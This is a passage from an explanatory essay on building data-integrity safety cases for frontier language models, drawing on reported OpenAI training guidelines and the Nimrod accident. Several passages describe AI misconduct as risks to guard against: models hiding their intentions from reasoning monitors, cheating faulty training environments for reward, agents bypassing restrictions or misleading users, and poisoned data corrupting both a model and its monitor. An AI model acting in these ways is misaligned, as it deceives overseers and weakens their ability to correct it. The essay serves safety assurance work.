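Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for traditional models such as image classifiers, not for large language models. The six premises are immediately hard to apply to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. The classifier's context is three hospitals and adult patients. A chatbot may write a poem, debug a bank's software and answer a question about drug doses within the same minute, so its developer can't list the hazards and derive data requirements from them in the same way. People also can't check trillions of words of training text, or say what it would mean for them all to be correct.

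Keeping the text unaltered is more manageable, because a developer can hash a huge collection almost as easily as a small one. However, hashing would also preserve any poisoned text already in the collection. A developer can only partly prove which data went into the model, since nobody has demonstrated a complete account of training at this scale. A model that reads web pages and email will also receive inputs outside the developer's assumptions. The argument therefore depends mostly on D5, the claim that undetected errors won't cause harm.

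Some proposals require the argument before there is a finished model to test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training as part of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Before training ends, a developer can test earlier models and checkpoints but not the final model, so evidence about the data matters more.

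The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for AI agents to clean up training data sets, along with manual review and quality checks. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account from a Chinese financial news site, adds that the agents should find and repair faulty training environments that could let a model score well by cheating. This is evidence for D2, in a setting where the "labels" are the scores that graders give. It would be stronger if the developer also had people check a random sample of the environments that the agents had passed, because an agent that learned from similar environments may not recognise their faults.

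One of the guidelines is a data requirement in the sense of D1, because it addresses a specific hazard by limiting what the model can learn from. Developers often monitor a model by reading its step-by-step reasoning, and a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore wants to withhold the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express.

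OpenAI also recommends keeping records of agents' actions in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them later. The stated purpose is to help investigate incidents, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own scored attempts, so the records of those attempts are also training data. If the developer stores the scores with them, it has much of the evidence for D3.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from a Chinese technology news site, reports a further recommendation that developers who discover a model is misaligned should easily be able to identify every later use of it, for example to generate or grade training data, so that they can undo its effects. Such provenance is needed because, as experiments on subliminal learning show, a model can pass on a trait through data that look harmless. Undoing the effects is harder than tracing them. If a misaligned model graded some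 of the answers used to train its successor, the developer may have to go back to a checkpoint from before those answers were used and retrain from there, which is expensive for a frontier model.

The guidelines omit most of the data argument. The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to the web text the model first learned from or to the inputs it receives in use. 卜 reports a requirement for tamper-proof records of agents' activity, but mentions neither a requirement for a signed baseline of the data sets nor an estimate of how many faulty environments remain after review. The chest-scan company used its figure of 200 wrong labels to work out how many errors its other safeguards had to withstand, and a developer can't do the same without such an estimate.

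By November 2026, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. Training data have no layer of their own, although they affect how well aligned a model is. The alignment tests OpenAI describes for its GPT-6.2 models measure behaviour, such as whether an agent bypasses restrictions or misleads users. Under one of OpenAI's new rules, frontier training should take place without live internet access, in order to contain the model. This may also help with D4, because a model without that access can't learn from web pages that nobody recorded.

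OpenAI can reasonably rely on these layers, because they can limit the harm from bad data even if nobody finds it. They protect less well if they share a cause of failure. For example, a monitor is often a language model too, and if it learned from the same web text as the model it watches, one planted document could affect both. A developer that can't inventory its training data should therefore at least record which data the model and its monitor have in common, and include some safeguards that aren't trained on data, such as ordinary code that blocks network access.

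### Do assurance cases create false confidence?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The work had become a paperwork exercise that was full of errors and missed important dangers.

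Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the assurance case format invites confirmation bias, because an engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give less weight to the rest. She would have engineers try to show that the system is dangerous. A data integrity argument seems especially prone to this bias because so much of its evidence consists of successful checks, such as a log of 200,000 matching hashes, which looks impressive even if the labels are wrong.

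Splitting an argument into premises can also hide how much doubt remains. If the company is 95% sure of each of D1 to D6, and they are independent, it should be only about 74% sure that all six are true. Without assuming independence, the figure could be as low as 70%. A reader who sees six claims, each marked "high confidence", may not realise that confidence in all six together should be lower. The 95% figures would also be mostly judgement, since nobody can measure the chance that a list of hazards is complete.

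Patterns such as AMLAS save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. For example, a company could fill in the data pattern for its chest scans, then copy the result for a classifier of children's scans, changing only the title. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines. He distrusts the practice of listing the remaining risks, presumably because the worst one may not be on the list. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but he thinks it would be a great improvement on current practice.

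Defenders can reply that a bad argument is easier to attack once it is written down. Without the claim tree, nobody would have noticed that the retraining test relied on an audit that was weak for the supplier's scans. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. There is little evidence from controlled studies on whether assurance cases prevent accidents, so both sides argue mostly from individual examples.

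The most promising remedy for confirmation bias is to assign someone to disagree. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist and the research lead or vice-president can then each veto the training run, and auditors should have enough access to check the argument. The dissenter still works for the same company and may own shares in it, so they need access to the evidence as well as permission to criticise it. At the chest-scan company, the dissenter could choose which labels the radiologist audits and secretly add a few wrong ones to see whether she finds them.
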